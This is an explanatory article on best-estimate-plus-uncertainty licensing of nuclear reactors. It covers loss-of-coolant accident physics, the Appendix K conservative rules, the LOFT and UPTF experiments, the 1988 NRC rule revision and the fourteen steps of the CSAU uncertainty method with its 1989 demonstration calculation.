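# Best-estimate-plus-uncertainty licensing and the CSAU method in nuclear reactor safety

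## Loss-of-coolant accidents and the computer codes that predict them

Best-estimate-plus-uncertainty (BEPU) licensing is a way to show a regulator that a nuclear reactor would survive a specified accident without dangerous fuel damage. The applicant predicts the accident as realistically as a computer program allows, estimates how far wrong the prediction could be, adds that uncertainty to the result and compares the total with a legal limit. US rules have permitted this since 1988. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) method to support the change, and it sets out the process in 14 steps. The older practice, conservative analysis, uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions and does not estimate the error.

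Both practices developed around the loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor core drains away. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* covers breaks of every size, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with coolant escaping from both ends. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, the main pipes are about 30 inches across, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026. The rule would let plants analyse the very largest breaks with less pessimistic assumptions because such breaks are so unlikely; none has ever occurred at a commercial plant.

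### Blowdown, refill and reflood

A pressurised water reactor holds its cooling water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300°C. Pumps drive the water through pipes called cold legs into the reactor vessel. The water flows down a ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall (the downcomer), turns in the space below the core (the lower plenum), rises past the fuel and leaves through the hot legs for the steam generators. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. In normal operation the cladding is at about 350°C. The peak cladding temperature (PCT) is the highest temperature the cladding reaches anywhere in the core during a loss-of-coolant accident, and most of the argument in this field is about it.

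When a cold leg breaks completely, the pressure collapses, much of the water flashes to steam, and the vessel empties through the break in about twenty or thirty seconds. This first phase is called blowdown. The chain reaction stops almost immediately, but the cladding temperature still jumps because two sources of heat remain. The centre of each fuel pellet was well over 1,000°C before the break, and this stored heat flows outward into the cladding as soon as the cladding surface dries and loses its cooling. The fission products also keep decaying, which produces heat at several per cent of full power in the first seconds.

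The temperature then usually peaks and begins to fall, because the escaping coolant still cools the rods. Thermopedia, an online encyclopaedia of heat transfer, describes the flow through the core reversing more than once and rewetting parts of the fuel, while leftover water drains back from the steam generators and hot legs. Even in the high-power regions that stay dry, blowdown removes about half of the heat.

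In the refill phase, the emergency core cooling system injects cold water into the unbroken cold legs. At first, steam rushing up the downcomer can carry some of this water around the downcomer and out of the break, which is called emergency coolant bypass. As the steam flow weakens, the water falls and fills the lower plenum. It reaches the bottom of the fuel more than half a minute after the break. Until then, the rods are surrounded almost entirely by steam, and decay heat heats them up again.

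Reflood begins when the water enters the core. Much of the cladding is by then too hot for liquid to touch, so the quench front, the line below which the rods are wet, climbs gradually. Steam and droplets rising from below cool the rods ahead of the front. According to Thermopedia, this cooling is probably the main reason the front can advance, with conduction along the cladding helping. Higher up, a rod keeps heating until the steam and droplets remove heat faster than decay supplies it, so its temperature peaks again. Some droplets reach the steam generators, which are still hot, and boil there. The extra steam must also flow to the break, which raises the pressure above the core and slows the incoming water, an effect called steam binding.

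One accident can have several temperature peaks with different causes. In a calculation for a four-loop Westinghouse plant, Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, found average peaks of 1162°F during blowdown, then 978°F and 758°F during reflood. Stored heat matters most for the blowdown peak. The later peaks depend more on how quickly water returns to the core, so changing an assumption can shift one peak a lot and barely affect another.

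Analysts make pessimistic assumptions in these calculations. The standard assumptions in *Large Break LOCA Analysis/Result* (Todreas, 2006), a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, include no corrective action by the operators for ten minutes and a further fault, such as a failed pump, in addition to the break.

### What the five limits protect

US rules set five acceptance criteria for the emergency cooling system:

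- The PCT must not exceed 2200°F (1204°C, or 1477 K).
- Oxidation must nowhere consume more than 17% of the cladding's original thickness.
- The reaction of cladding with water or steam must not generate more than 1% of the hydrogen that the cladding around the fuel could produce if all of it reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
- After the emergency system has done its first job, cooling must continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

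The regulation applies these limits to *calculated* values. A plant complies by virtue of a prediction.

The temperature and oxidation limits both guard against brittle cladding. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *LOCA Criteria Basis and Test Methodology* (2011) describes how hot zirconium reacts with steam, forming an oxide scale on the surface and a layer of metal rich in dissolved oxygen beneath it. Both layers are brittle, so only the remaining inner metal can carry load, and oxygen gradually diffuses into that too. When cold water reaches the rod, the steam film around it collapses, the surface temperature drops sharply, and the thermal shock can shatter a badly oxidised tube. A heap of broken cladding and fuel is much harder to cool than a lattice of upright rods.

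The figures go back to a public hearing in 1973. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) examines its records. The main evidence was a set of tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which Hobson oxidised cladding tubes in steam, quenched them in water, cut them into short rings and squashed the rings to see whether they bent or broke. From these tests the regulator's staff concluded that the brittle layers should make up no more than 44% of the wall. They then replaced the 44% limit with the 17% limit on oxidation, calculated with a prescribed equation, as a better way of specifying much the same thing.

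Hot oxidised tubes also comfortably survived sudden cooling in quench tests. The commissioners found these results reassuring but would not base the limit on them, because that would have assumed more knowledge of events inside the core than they thought anyone had. They preferred to require that the cladding stay ductile, as "the best guarantee of its remaining intact".

Hobson's boundary between ductile and brittle behaviour holds only for oxidation below 2200°F (1204°C), so 17% oxidation is not a safe limit at higher temperatures. Hache and Chung describe a fuel rod in Phebus, a French test programme, that broke up at only about 16% oxidation after reaching roughly 1330°C. They attribute the early failure to extra mechanical restraint in the bundle of rods, which the simpler quench tests lacked.

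The temperature limit also keeps the core away from a runaway reaction. Zirconium gives off heat as it oxidizes. According to Imperial College London's *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA) phenomena*, this heat may exceed decay heat at 1450–1500°C, and the reaction becomes self-sustaining at 1550–1650°C unless water quenches the metal. The limit is about 250°C below 1450°C.

The hydrogen criterion limits how much hydrogen could collect and burn in the containment building. Because it applies to the core as a whole, it also rules out widespread oxidation that stays under 17% at every point.

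Coolable geometry was the original aim. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation*, conclude that the temperature and oxidation limits began as stand-ins for it, and that the regulator kept the general requirement as a safeguard against unforeseen kinds of failure. Cladding that is still ductile, for instance, can balloon and narrow the channels between rods. The long-term cooling criterion exists because decay heat continues after the first few minutes, so a core that survives reflood can still overheat if the water stops.

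### What a system code solves

To calculate a PCT, analysts use a system code, a program that follows steam, water and heat through the whole reactor. It keeps accounts of mass, momentum and energy. In each small region of the plant, whatever flows in must flow out, accumulate or change form. For the steam in a pipe, the mass account reads

∂(αρ)/∂t + ∂(αρu)/∂x = Γ

where α is the fraction of the space that steam occupies, ρ its density, u its velocity and Γ the rate at which water turns into steam. Codes of the most common type solve one such equation for the mass, one for the momentum and one for the energy of each of the two fluids, along with the conduction of heat through the fuel and the metal.

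The quantities in the equation are averages over a region, because a pipe during blowdown holds far too many bubbles, films, droplets and eddies to compute one by one across a power plant. Averaging discards the shape of the boundary between steam and water. Γ depends on that shape, because a cloud of fine droplets has far more surface than a single pool of the same volume and evaporates much faster. The averaged equations therefore cannot determine Γ on their own. The same is true of every other exchange between the fluids or with a wall, including friction, the drag of steam on droplets and the heat leaving the cladding.

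Closure relations fill these gaps. They are formulas that researchers fit to experiments. For heat leaving a rod, the code computes

q = h (T_wall − T_fluid)

with q the heat flow per unit of surface, and takes h, the heat transfer coefficient, from a closure relation. The value of h can differ by a factor of a hundred or more between a surface that boils water and one that steam alone cools. A code therefore needs many such formulas, plus rules for deciding which one applies at a given place and moment. The conservation laws are not in doubt. Most of the doubt about the physics in a system code lies in the closure relations, and above all in their use under conditions that the original experiments did not cover.

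The user's choices also affect the result of a calculation. The user must first divide the plant into connected volumes, a step called nodalization. If the user models the downcomer during refill as a single stack of rings, each ring has one average water velocity, so the calculation cannot show water falling on one side while steam blows upward on the other. Splitting each ring into sectors makes that pattern possible but slows the calculation. Using more volumes does not always improve the answer, because developers tested the closure relations with volumes of particular sizes.

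The user must also supply numbers that the code lacks, such as the pressure loss where a flow passage suddenly changes shape. D'Auria and Galassi warn in *Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty Approach in Nuclear Reactor Safety and Licensing* that the chosen values can change the results enormously. US rules class a change or error in the model as significant if it shifts the calculated PCT by more than 50°F, so users need to choose these values carefully.

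### Tests, errors and a worked example

Experiments come in two main kinds. A separate-effect test isolates one process or component, such as steam blowing upward against falling water in a model downcomer, and can show fairly directly whether a particular closure relation is accurate. An integral-effect test runs a whole accident in a scaled model of the entire cooling system, so it shows whether the parts of a code work together. However, a code's errors can cancel, so one that lets too little water into the core but cools the rods too well might still predict the right temperature. D'Auria and Galassi estimate that there are a few thousand integral tests and several tens of thousands of separate-effect and more basic tests.

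When analysts compare a code with such tests, they look for bias and scatter. Bias is error in a consistent direction, as when a code predicts temperatures that are too low on average. Scatter is the spread of the individual errors around their average. Analysts can correct for a known bias, but they have to make an allowance for scatter.

Conservative analysis handles both by making pessimistic assumptions, such as more decay heat than anyone expects. D'Auria and Galassi say that engineers have always used the word "conservative" to mask a lack of knowledge. The method is simple and often safe, but it doesn't show how far the calculated temperature is from the likely one. A best-estimate analysis is only as pessimistic as present knowledge requires, and analysts have to state its uncertainty openly.

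An invented plant shows the arithmetic. Say the code gives a PCT of 1500°F. Comparisons with experiments suggest that it runs 60°F too low on average, with a scatter whose standard deviation is 150°F. If the scatter follows a bell curve, 95% of outcomes fall below the corrected mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, which is about 247°F:

1500 + 60 + 247 = 1807°F

That is 393°F under the limit, so the plant passes. A second plant with the same errors and a best estimate of 1950°F has a total of 2257°F and fails, although its best estimate alone is 250°F below the limit. The regulation requires "a high level of probability" that the criteria would not be exceeded, which is customarily read as 95%. Analysts often estimate the spread from a limited number of code runs, so they also state their confidence in the bound, commonly as 95/95 (95% of outcomes, with 95% confidence).

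The sum is only as accurate as the 60 and the 150. Those numbers come from test rigs, but the regulator needs to know how large the errors are in a power plant. Full-size models of some parts exist, including the downcomer, but nobody has cut the main pipe of a full-size power reactor to measure how hot the fuel gets. Boyack and colleagues accepted that a code's measured accuracy on reduced-scale facilities does not "transfer directly to the full-size plant", and gave such comparisons a supporting role. A code could agree with every test on record and still be wrong about the plant if the error appears only at full size or only when all the processes interact there. No existing experiment would reveal such an error.

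## The conservative rule of 1974 and the experiments behind its revision

The five limits came out of a dispute over whether emergency cooling would work. In late 1970, engineers at the US government's Idaho laboratory began blowdown tests on Semiscale, a small rig with electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel. Steam carried most of the emergency water out through the break before it could reach the rods. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated nuclear power until the NRC replaced it in 1975, issued interim criteria on 29 June 1971 and continued to license plants. Critics attacked the criteria, and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared their doubts. Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes a lawsuit in which Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth accused the AEC of abusing its discretion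 by licensing twenty plants under the interim criteria.

By then the AEC was holding a public hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), AEC employees made up the board that took the evidence. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which the Union of Concerned Scientists did the technical work. The AEC announced its decision in December 1973, and the rule took effect in January 1974.

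Besides setting the limits, the rule specified in Appendix K how analysts had to calculate a plant's performance against them. The appendix contains about 40 required and acceptable features, according to an NRC paper on decay heat, and following it was originally the only way to comply. Westinghouse, which supplied more of the country's reactors than any other manufacturer, said the new rule treated break sizes and decay heat more conservatively than the interim criteria had.

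### How Appendix K raises the predicted temperature

The appendix is still in force, and eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* keeps the requirements that mattered most in 1974. Under one of them, analysts must take decay heat values from a draft 1971 American Nuclear Society standard, assuming the reactor has been running indefinitely, and multiply them by 1.2. The extra heat matters most during refill, when the rods warm at a rate proportional to the decay heat. A rod that would have gained 100°C before the water arrived gains about 120°C in the calculation.

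For a cold-leg break, analysts must also subtract from the calculated water inventory of the vessel all the emergency water injected during the bypass period, which ends when the calculation shows that steam no longer sweeps the water out of the break. Refill then takes longer, and reflood starts with hotter cladding.

Appendix K does not let analysts assume a return to nucleate boiling during blowdown. In nucleate boiling, bubbles form on a wet surface and carry heat away efficiently. Above a certain heat flow, called the critical heat flux, vapour blankets the surface and cooling drops sharply. Once a code predicts this at some point on a fuel rod, analysts may not use nucleate boiling there again until reflood, even if the calculated conditions would let the surface rewet. The calculation therefore keeps more of the stored heat in the fuel, and the rod enters refill hotter.

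Other requirements are also conservative. Analysts must calculate the reaction of zirconium and steam with the Baker-Just equation of 1962, and assume that the supply of steam never limits the reaction. When water rises through the core at less than one inch per second, they may count only cooling by steam, although droplets also cool the rods in a real reflood.

Boyack and colleagues report an early study of the combined effect of such assumptions. Analysts began with a calculation under Appendix K rules and then removed five conservatisms one at a time. The first three concerned the zirconium reaction, decay heat and bypass. The last two concerned how much water drops out of the steam in the upper plenum, the space above the core, and how much falls back. Removing all five lowered the reflood peak by about 700°F (390 K) but barely changed the blowdown peak.

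The total reduction is more informative than any one assumption's share of it, because the assumptions interact. Zirconium reacts more slowly at lower temperatures, so removing the assumption about this reaction last would have lowered the calculated temperature less than removing it first. None of the five assumptions concerned the heat stored in the fuel, which largely determines the blowdown peak, so the study could not show how pessimistic the rule was about that peak. The study also compared one calculation with another, so only an experiment could show whether the lower temperature was more accurate.

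### What happened in LOFT

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho was a 50 MW pressurised water reactor. One active loop represented three loops of a commercial plant, and a second loop had quick-opening valves to simulate the break. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes its large-break tests as the only ones on a complete cooling system with a nuclear core. Earlier rigs such as Semiscale used electrically heated rods, which cool at a different rate from nuclear fuel during blowdown, so their tests could not establish how real fuel would behave.

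Operators ran the first nuclear test, L2-2, in December 1978 at half power. The cladding at first heated up as predicted and reached 789 K. Then, about 5.5 seconds after the break, water began to quench the entire core, which nobody had predicted. This happened because the water at the break had reached its boiling point at about 3.4 seconds, which slowed its escape. The pumps in the unbroken loop were still delivering cooler water, so more entered the vessel than left it, and the surplus rose through the core. The code had overestimated the flow out of the break by as much as 120 kg per second and calculated stagnant flow at the core outlet. Under Appendix K, analysts could not have counted this rewetting even if the code had predicted it.

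Later tests were more severe, but every measured peak stayed below the limit of 1477 K:

| Test | Highest heat output per metre of fuel | Measured peak | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2 | 26 kW | 789 K | Missed the early quench |
| L2-3 | 39 kW | 914 K | About 70 K too high; prediction missed the early quench |
| L2-5 | 40 kW | 1077 K | 1082 K, but much too early |
| LP-LB-1 | 52 kW | 1261 K | About 60 K too low, in a calculation made after the test |

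For L2-5, which later became a standard case for comparing uncertainty methods, operators disconnected the pumps from their flywheels, so the pumps stopped almost at once and could not cause the early quench. The predicted peak temperature differed from the measured one by 5 K, but the code predicted the peak at the wrong time and missed a separate quench that spread down from the top of the core.

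The LP-LB-1 test simulated a plant near its British licensing limits, with a reduced supply of emergency water. The calculation used TRAC, a realistic system code that the NRC was developing. It started from the measured initial conditions but still predicted too low a temperature, which shows that a realistic code can be wrong in the unsafe direction.

There was also some doubt about the measurements. Technicians had fixed thermocouples to the outside of the cladding, where they acted as small cooling fins and might have caused the quench. Experiments on single rods and small bundles elsewhere persuaded Modro and colleagues that the quench was real. They also concluded that the thermocouples lowered the measured blowdown peaks, so the true margins are somewhat smaller than those in the table. In 1989 nobody had settled how large a correction to apply.

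### Why a small reactor cannot copy a large one

Scaling means choosing a test's size and operating conditions so that the processes that dominate in the plant also dominate in the test. Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023), in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling*, define scale distortion as any difference between a value in the plant and the corresponding value in the experiment or calculation, and they regard some distortion as inevitable. Designers try to reproduce the processes that matter most and accept errors in the rest, but specialists still disagree about how much distortion is tolerable.

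LOFT shows how matching one quantity spoils another. The rise in coolant temperature through the core is roughly

ΔT = P / (G A c)

where P is the power of an average rod, G the flow of coolant per unit of area, A the flow area beside each rod and c the heat capacity of the water. LOFT's rods had nearly the same spacing as those at Zion, a commercial plant, so A was almost the same. The core, however, was 1.68 m long against Zion's 3.68 m. For L2-3, the operators matched Zion's highest heat output per metre and its coolant temperature rise of 32 K. Because LOFT's core was short and its power more concentrated in hot spots, an average rod produced only 28 kW, against 90 kW at Zion. To get the same temperature rise from so much less heat, they had to cut the flow to about 1,250 kg per second per square metre, a third of Zion's 3,700. At Zion's flow, the water would have warmed by only about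 11 K.

That distortion affects the most surprising result from LOFT, because whether a hot surface stays dry or rewets depends partly on the flow past it. Modro and colleagues attribute the failed L2-3 prediction to a critical heat flux formula that was unsuitable for the low flows at which the rods rewetted, between 100 and 600 kg per second per square metre. LOFT showed that an early quench can happen in a nuclear core, but codes were still needed to calculate how strong it would be in a core more than twice as long, with three times the initial flow. Modro and colleagues expected an early quench in commercial plants too, unless the pumps stopped as abruptly as they had in L2-5.

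Size can also change the flow pattern. Rising steam may hold back water all the way round a narrow downcomer, while in a wide one water can fall on one side as steam escapes on the other. Mascari and colleagues conclude from the bypass experiments that scaling analysis in general works only while the underlying physics stays the same, and that no extrapolation from small rigs can predict a new flow pattern at a larger size.

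### Full-scale tests of emergency water delivery

In the 1970s even the largest test facilities, including LOFT, were hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a plant. Germany, Japan and the United States considered building a complete full-scale facility but rejected it as too expensive and technically impractical, so they divided the problem (Damerell and Simons, 1993, *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program*). Japan built two facilities with heated cores at about one-twentieth scale. Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF), which had a full-size vessel and downcomer, with equipment that injected steam and water in place of the core. The United States supplied instruments and the TRAC code, which linked the results. The programme lasted about 15 years and cost about $500 million.

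In the full-scale tests, steam swept away nearly all the water injected into the cold leg next to the break, but most of the water from the other cold legs fell through the downcomer while the pressure was still dropping. By the end of blowdown, this water had filled the lower plenum to the bottom edge of the core barrel. Appendix K requires analysts to discard it. Damerell and Simons estimate that its early arrival reduces heating during refill by about 100 K.

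The tests also showed that much of the water leaving the core drops out of the steam before it reaches the steam generators, which delays steam binding by 20 to 30 seconds. Damerell and Simons estimated that this lowers the peak temperature during reflood by about 180 K, compared with a case in which no water drops out. The result supports one of the early study's relaxations, which changed the treatment of the same process.

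The customary assumption that the downcomer stays full during reflood turned out to be slightly unsafe, because a full downcomer provides the most pressure to drive water into the core. In the tests, steam dragged water out through the break and hot walls boiled some of the rest, which in a plant could lower the level by up to a metre. The steam dragged out more water in larger facilities, so tests in small rigs had underestimated the loss. The lower level raises the peak temperature by about 15 K. UPTF had no fuel, so all these temperature effects are estimates based on flows and water levels. Even so, the errors in the safe direction were far larger than this one.

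### The case for large margins and the case against

The simplest argument for Appendix K is that analysts can follow it without defending an estimate of their own error. When the NRC proposed an alternative in 1987, 17 of the 21 commenters who addressed the old method's future wanted it to stay available indefinitely. Some said that a plant with nothing to gain from a realistic analysis should not have to pay for one.

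Large margins can also cover undiscovered mistakes. The Federal Register notice of the final rule (1988) describes an example. Appendix K had listed the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation as an acceptable formula for heat transfer, but later research showed that it overestimates cooling under some conditions. The NRC removed it from the list but let plants with approved models keep using it, because the other pessimistic assumptions more than made up for the error. That permission ends once changes to a model lower its calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more. The 15 K error in the downcomer level is similar, and a smaller margin would have left less room for either error.

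The main argument against the appendix is that it describes an accident that would not happen. An analyst who leaves out cooling water that would have arrived and rewetting that would have occurred gets both the sequence of events and the temperature wrong. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, a study that used licensing codes from the manufacturer Combustion Engineering, calls such a model unsuited to showing the likely result and notes that nobody had quantified its conservatism. The NRC warned that inaccurate calculations could lead to poorer cooling systems and operating procedures. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators had already asked the industry for more realistic models of small breaks, which are much more probable than large ones.

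The appendix could also restrict a plant in ways that did little for safety. According to Westinghouse, the loss-of-coolant calculation limited most of its plants. A lower calculated temperature would let them run some fuel at higher power, which gives designers more freedom to arrange the core so that fewer neutrons strike the vessel wall. Neutrons make the steel brittle and more likely to crack when cold water suddenly reaches it. The margin required for a very improbable loss-of-coolant accident could therefore increase the risk of the vessel cracking, which is also very improbable.

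The revision also had financial stakes, since the NRC valued a 5% increase in a plant's power at $18 million to $127 million. One commenter called the revision illegal because it rested solely on cost savings, and saw nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that the conservatisms had "served the public well in 1974", when knowledge was poor, but that margins should shrink as uncertainty does. It acknowledged that plants might use the change to reduce their emergency cooling equipment, and that the net effect on safety would vary from plant to plant. It also argued that a large break was so improbable that the choice of method hardly affected public risk. If so, the old margin added little safety, and replacing it could not improve safety much except through side effects such as protecting the vessel.

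### From the 1983 compromise to the 1988 rule

The first step towards realistic analysis kept Appendix K in place. In November 1983 an NRC staff paper, SECY-83-472, accepted an approach in which analysts estimated the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of outcomes would not exceed, but still had to show that their model complied with the appendix. According to Boyack and colleagues, the NRC licensed such a method in 1985 for boiling water reactors, in which water boils in the core. The method was based on General Electric's SAFER and GESTR codes. By 1988 most General Electric plants could get relief from their operating limits in this way.

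The NRC published the full revision on 16 September 1988, and it took effect a month later. Applicants could keep using Appendix K, or they could drop its required features if they used a realistic model, compared it with relevant experiments and accounted for its uncertainty. The NRC prescribed no statistical method in the Federal Register notice. It accepted the 95th percentile as a high enough probability, but acknowledged that the problem was too complex to calculate that probability with full rigour, so it required analysts to state their simplifying assumptions. It decided against adding a fixed margin because that would have defeated the purpose of a realistic estimate.

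The revision also relaxed the rules for reporting errors in a model. A change used to count as significant if it moved the calculated peak temperature by more than 20°F, and the new rule raised that threshold to 50°F. Plants must add up the sizes of errors regardless of direction, so an error of 40°F upward and another of 40°F downward count as 80°F. The plant must report them within 30 days even though the calculated peak has not changed.

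The NRC revised the rule before all the test results were available. One commenter objected that there were not yet full-scale data on bypass. The NRC answered that UPTF had completed one such test, which showed more margin than the small-rig tests had suggested, and that the remaining tests would only reduce the uncertainty. Later results confirmed this for bypass.

The uncertainty calculation was the weaker point. The NRC called the methodology "new and untried", except for General Electric's work. Its advisory committee and a second group of reviewers generally approved of the method the agency was developing, which became CSAU. But nobody had yet applied it to a small break or to the reflood part of a large one, and some reviewers doubted that anyone could. The NRC went ahead anyway because applicants could use other methods, and it promised to finish the demonstration in time to check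 the first applications.

In May 1989 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.157, its advice on how to make a best-estimate calculation under the new rule. The guide was still in its original version 24 years later, when NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2013) found that it lacked newer data and left the problem for a future revision.

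## The CSAU method and its 1989 demonstration calculation

Under Regulatory Guide 1.157, CSAU is an acceptable but not required way to meet the revised rule. *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology* (Carlson, 2003), a set of slides on a later method by the reactor vendor Framatome, briefly describes CSAU's origins. In the mid-1980s the NRC appointed a Technical Program Group to work out how to do a best-estimate analysis and defend its uncertainty. The members came from the NRC, the national laboratories and universities. Carlson notes that nobody came from industry, although two of the ten people who wrote the group's 1988 overview worked for a consulting firm.

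The NRC also needed a way to audit applicants' calculations. Boyack and colleagues therefore aimed for a procedure that an outsider could trace from the first assumption to the final number, including where expert opinion had filled gaps in the data. They presented it in October 1988, together with a demonstration on a real plant design. Their full 351-page report followed in December 1989. The demonstration figures below come from the 1988 overview.

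### The fourteen steps

CSAU gives the uncertainty of one code version for one accident in one type of plant. If any of these changes, analysts must redo at least part of the work, because different processes may control the temperature. Boyack and colleagues group the steps into three elements. Steps 1 to 6 establish whether the code can calculate the accident, steps 7 to 10 measure its errors against experiments, and steps 11 to 14 carry those errors into the plant calculation.

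| Step | What it uses | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specify the accident | The safety question | A defined sequence of events |
| 2. Select the plant | The accident | A particular design to model |
| 3. Identify and rank processes | Steps 1 and 2, test data, code runs, expert opinion | A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) |
| 4. Select a frozen code | Available versions | One version that nobody may change during the assessment |
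| 5. Document the code | Manuals, earlier assessments | A record of each closure relation, its data and its accuracy |
| 6. Determine applicability | The PIRT and the documents | A verdict on the code and a list of its deficiencies |
| 7. Choose the tests | The PIRT and the deficiencies | A matrix of separate-effect and integral-effect tests |
| 8. Define the nodalization | Plant design, experience, trial calculations | One scheme for both the plant and the test rigs |
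| 9. Determine accuracy | Code predictions and test results | A bias and a spread for each important process |
| 10. Determine the effect of scale | The same comparison at several sizes | An extra bias or a wider range for the full-size plant |
| 11. Determine the effect of the reactor's state | Operating data, manufacturing tolerances | Ranges for the conditions before the accident |
| 12. Run sensitivity calculations | The ranges from steps 9 to 11 | The effect of each uncertainty on the PCT |
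| 13. Combine the uncertainties | Step 12 and any separate biases | A mean and a 95% value |
| 14. State the total | The combined result | A statement to compare with the legal limit |

The ranking in step 3 saves money, because quantifying every process in a large break would cost too much and many barely affect the peak temperature. But a process the experts rank low gets no uncertainty range, so it adds nothing to the total uncertainty even if the experts were wrong about it.

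Analysts freeze the code because its measured accuracy applies only to the version they tested. If developers later improve a formula, the old comparisons no longer apply to the current version. For step 5, the NRC asked its contractors for a new kind of document that explains where each closure relation came from, what data support it and whether it holds at plant size.

In step 8, analysts must divide the test rigs into volumes in the same way as the plant. A coarse division, or nodalization, introduces errors. When the test calculations use the same nodalization as the plant calculation, their differences from the measurements include these errors as well as errors in the physics.

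Separate-effect tests, some in full-size facilities where these exist, supply most of the numbers in steps 9 and 10. Integral-effect tests serve mainly as a check. If the uncertainty estimated for the plant differs considerably from the errors seen in LOFT or Semiscale, the analysis probably contains an error.

In Step 13, the analyst chooses how to combine the errors, and the choice can change the result. Two errors of 100°F each total 200°F if added directly. If they are independent, the analyst can instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 141°F. Boyack and colleagues require the analyst to justify the chosen method, and they describe the whole procedure as a framework in which others can use different techniques.

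Prosek and Mavko (1999) took up that offer in *Evaluating Code Uncertainty*, applying CSAU to a small break in a two-loop Westinghouse-type plant. They used a different system code, RELAP5, and borrowed tools from a rival uncertainty method to check the nodalization. The peak temperature still left enough margin after they added the uncertainty. They called the structure of CSAU universal because it does not prescribe tools. They also showed that the method could be applied to a small break, which some reviewers had doubted in 1988.

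### From forty processes to seven parameters

The demonstration concerned a large cold-leg break in a four-loop Westinghouse plant whose fuel assemblies each hold a 17-by-17 array of rods and guide tubes. The frozen code was Version 14.3 of TRAC-PF1/MOD1. Experts listed more than 40 processes in a dozen parts of the plant and then ranked them with a formal procedure for subjective judgements. Six came out as most important:

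- the flow out of the break
- the heat stored in the fuel and the fuel's response
- the behaviour of the pumps when steam mixes with the water
- steam binding
- emergency coolant bypass
- gas that does not condense, chiefly nitrogen

Analysts cannot type "stored heat" into TRAC. They had to find the quantities in the code that govern it, and there were at least eight, from the conductivity of the pellets to the way power varies across them. Brookhaven National Laboratory built a simple model of a single fuel rod, which could be solved without TRAC, and used it to weed out the quantities that mattered little. For the blowdown peak, seven uncertain parameters remained:

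- the peaking factor, which compares the power of the hottest part of the fuel with the average
- the conductance of the gap between pellet and cladding
- the conductivity of the fuel
- the heat transfer coefficient between the rod and the fluid
- the surface temperature below which liquid can touch the cladding again
- the discharge coefficient, a multiplier on the flow out of the break
- the pump characteristic, which describes how well a pump moves a mixture of steam and water

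The first three determine how much heat the pellets hold and how fast they release it. The next two determine how well the rod transfers that heat to the coolant. The break and the pumps control the flow through the core, and that flow caused the early quench in LOFT's first nuclear test.

The group assigned each parameter a range and a probability distribution. It based the ranges on tests, the fuel's manufacturing tolerances and the fuel's changes as it burns. It chose a uniform distribution for every parameter, which treats all values within the range as equally likely and values outside it as impossible. Boyack and colleagues gave two reasons for this choice. The group's literature search had found no evidence that the experimental errors followed any particular distribution, and a uniform distribution requires the least prior knowledge.

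That choice is reasonable, but it affects the result. A uniform distribution has a standard deviation of about 29% of its full range. If the analyst instead treats the range as two standard deviations either side of the mean of a normal distribution, the figure is 25%. The uniform distribution therefore assumes slightly larger typical errors, but it excludes any value outside the range. The result also depends heavily on where the analysts set the ends of the range, which often involves judgement.

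### A formula in place of the code

Once each parameter had a range, analysts would ideally have run TRAC for thousands of random combinations of values, but computers of the 1980s were far too slow. Even a grid with three values for each of the seven parameters would have required calculating 2,187 temperatures.

The group used a response surface instead. This is a formula, fitted to a modest number of code results, that estimates the temperature for any other combination of inputs. A common form is a polynomial:

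T ≈ a₀ + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

where T is the peak temperature, each x is one of the parameters and the coefficients a come from the fit. The products of two parameters matter because the parameters can reinforce each other. The temperature drop across the gap between pellet and cladding, for example, is proportional to the heat flowing through it. A poorly conducting gap therefore stores more extra heat in a high-power rod than in a low-power one, and a formula that simply added the two effects would miss this.

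The group fitted its surfaces to 184 peak temperatures calculated with TRAC. One parameter differed from its normal value for 22 of these temperatures, two for 98, three for 57 and four for 7. The group then drew 50,000 random combinations of the inputs, used the fitted surfaces to calculate a temperature for each, and took the mean and the 95th percentile of the results. For the blowdown peak, the 95th percentile was 1447°F.

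Fifty thousand samples make the random sampling error negligible, since the proportion of samples above the true 95th percentile would typically vary by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But the samples contain no more information about the accident than the 184 temperatures did, and any misfit in the formula affects all of them. None of the 184 cases changed more than four parameters at once, while nearly every random sample changes all seven. The formula therefore estimates temperatures for combinations that TRAC never calculated, which works only if there are no strong interactions among five or more parameters. Later methods avoid this problem by running the code itself with random inputs.

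### Corrections for what the sampling left out

The sampling covered errors that the group could express as a range for a parameter in the code. It could not cover processes that TRAC did not model, or formulas that no adjustment within their range could correct. It also left out errors that the group had too little data, time or money to include. The group estimated five such biases separately, mostly with bounding calculations, and added them to the sampled result.

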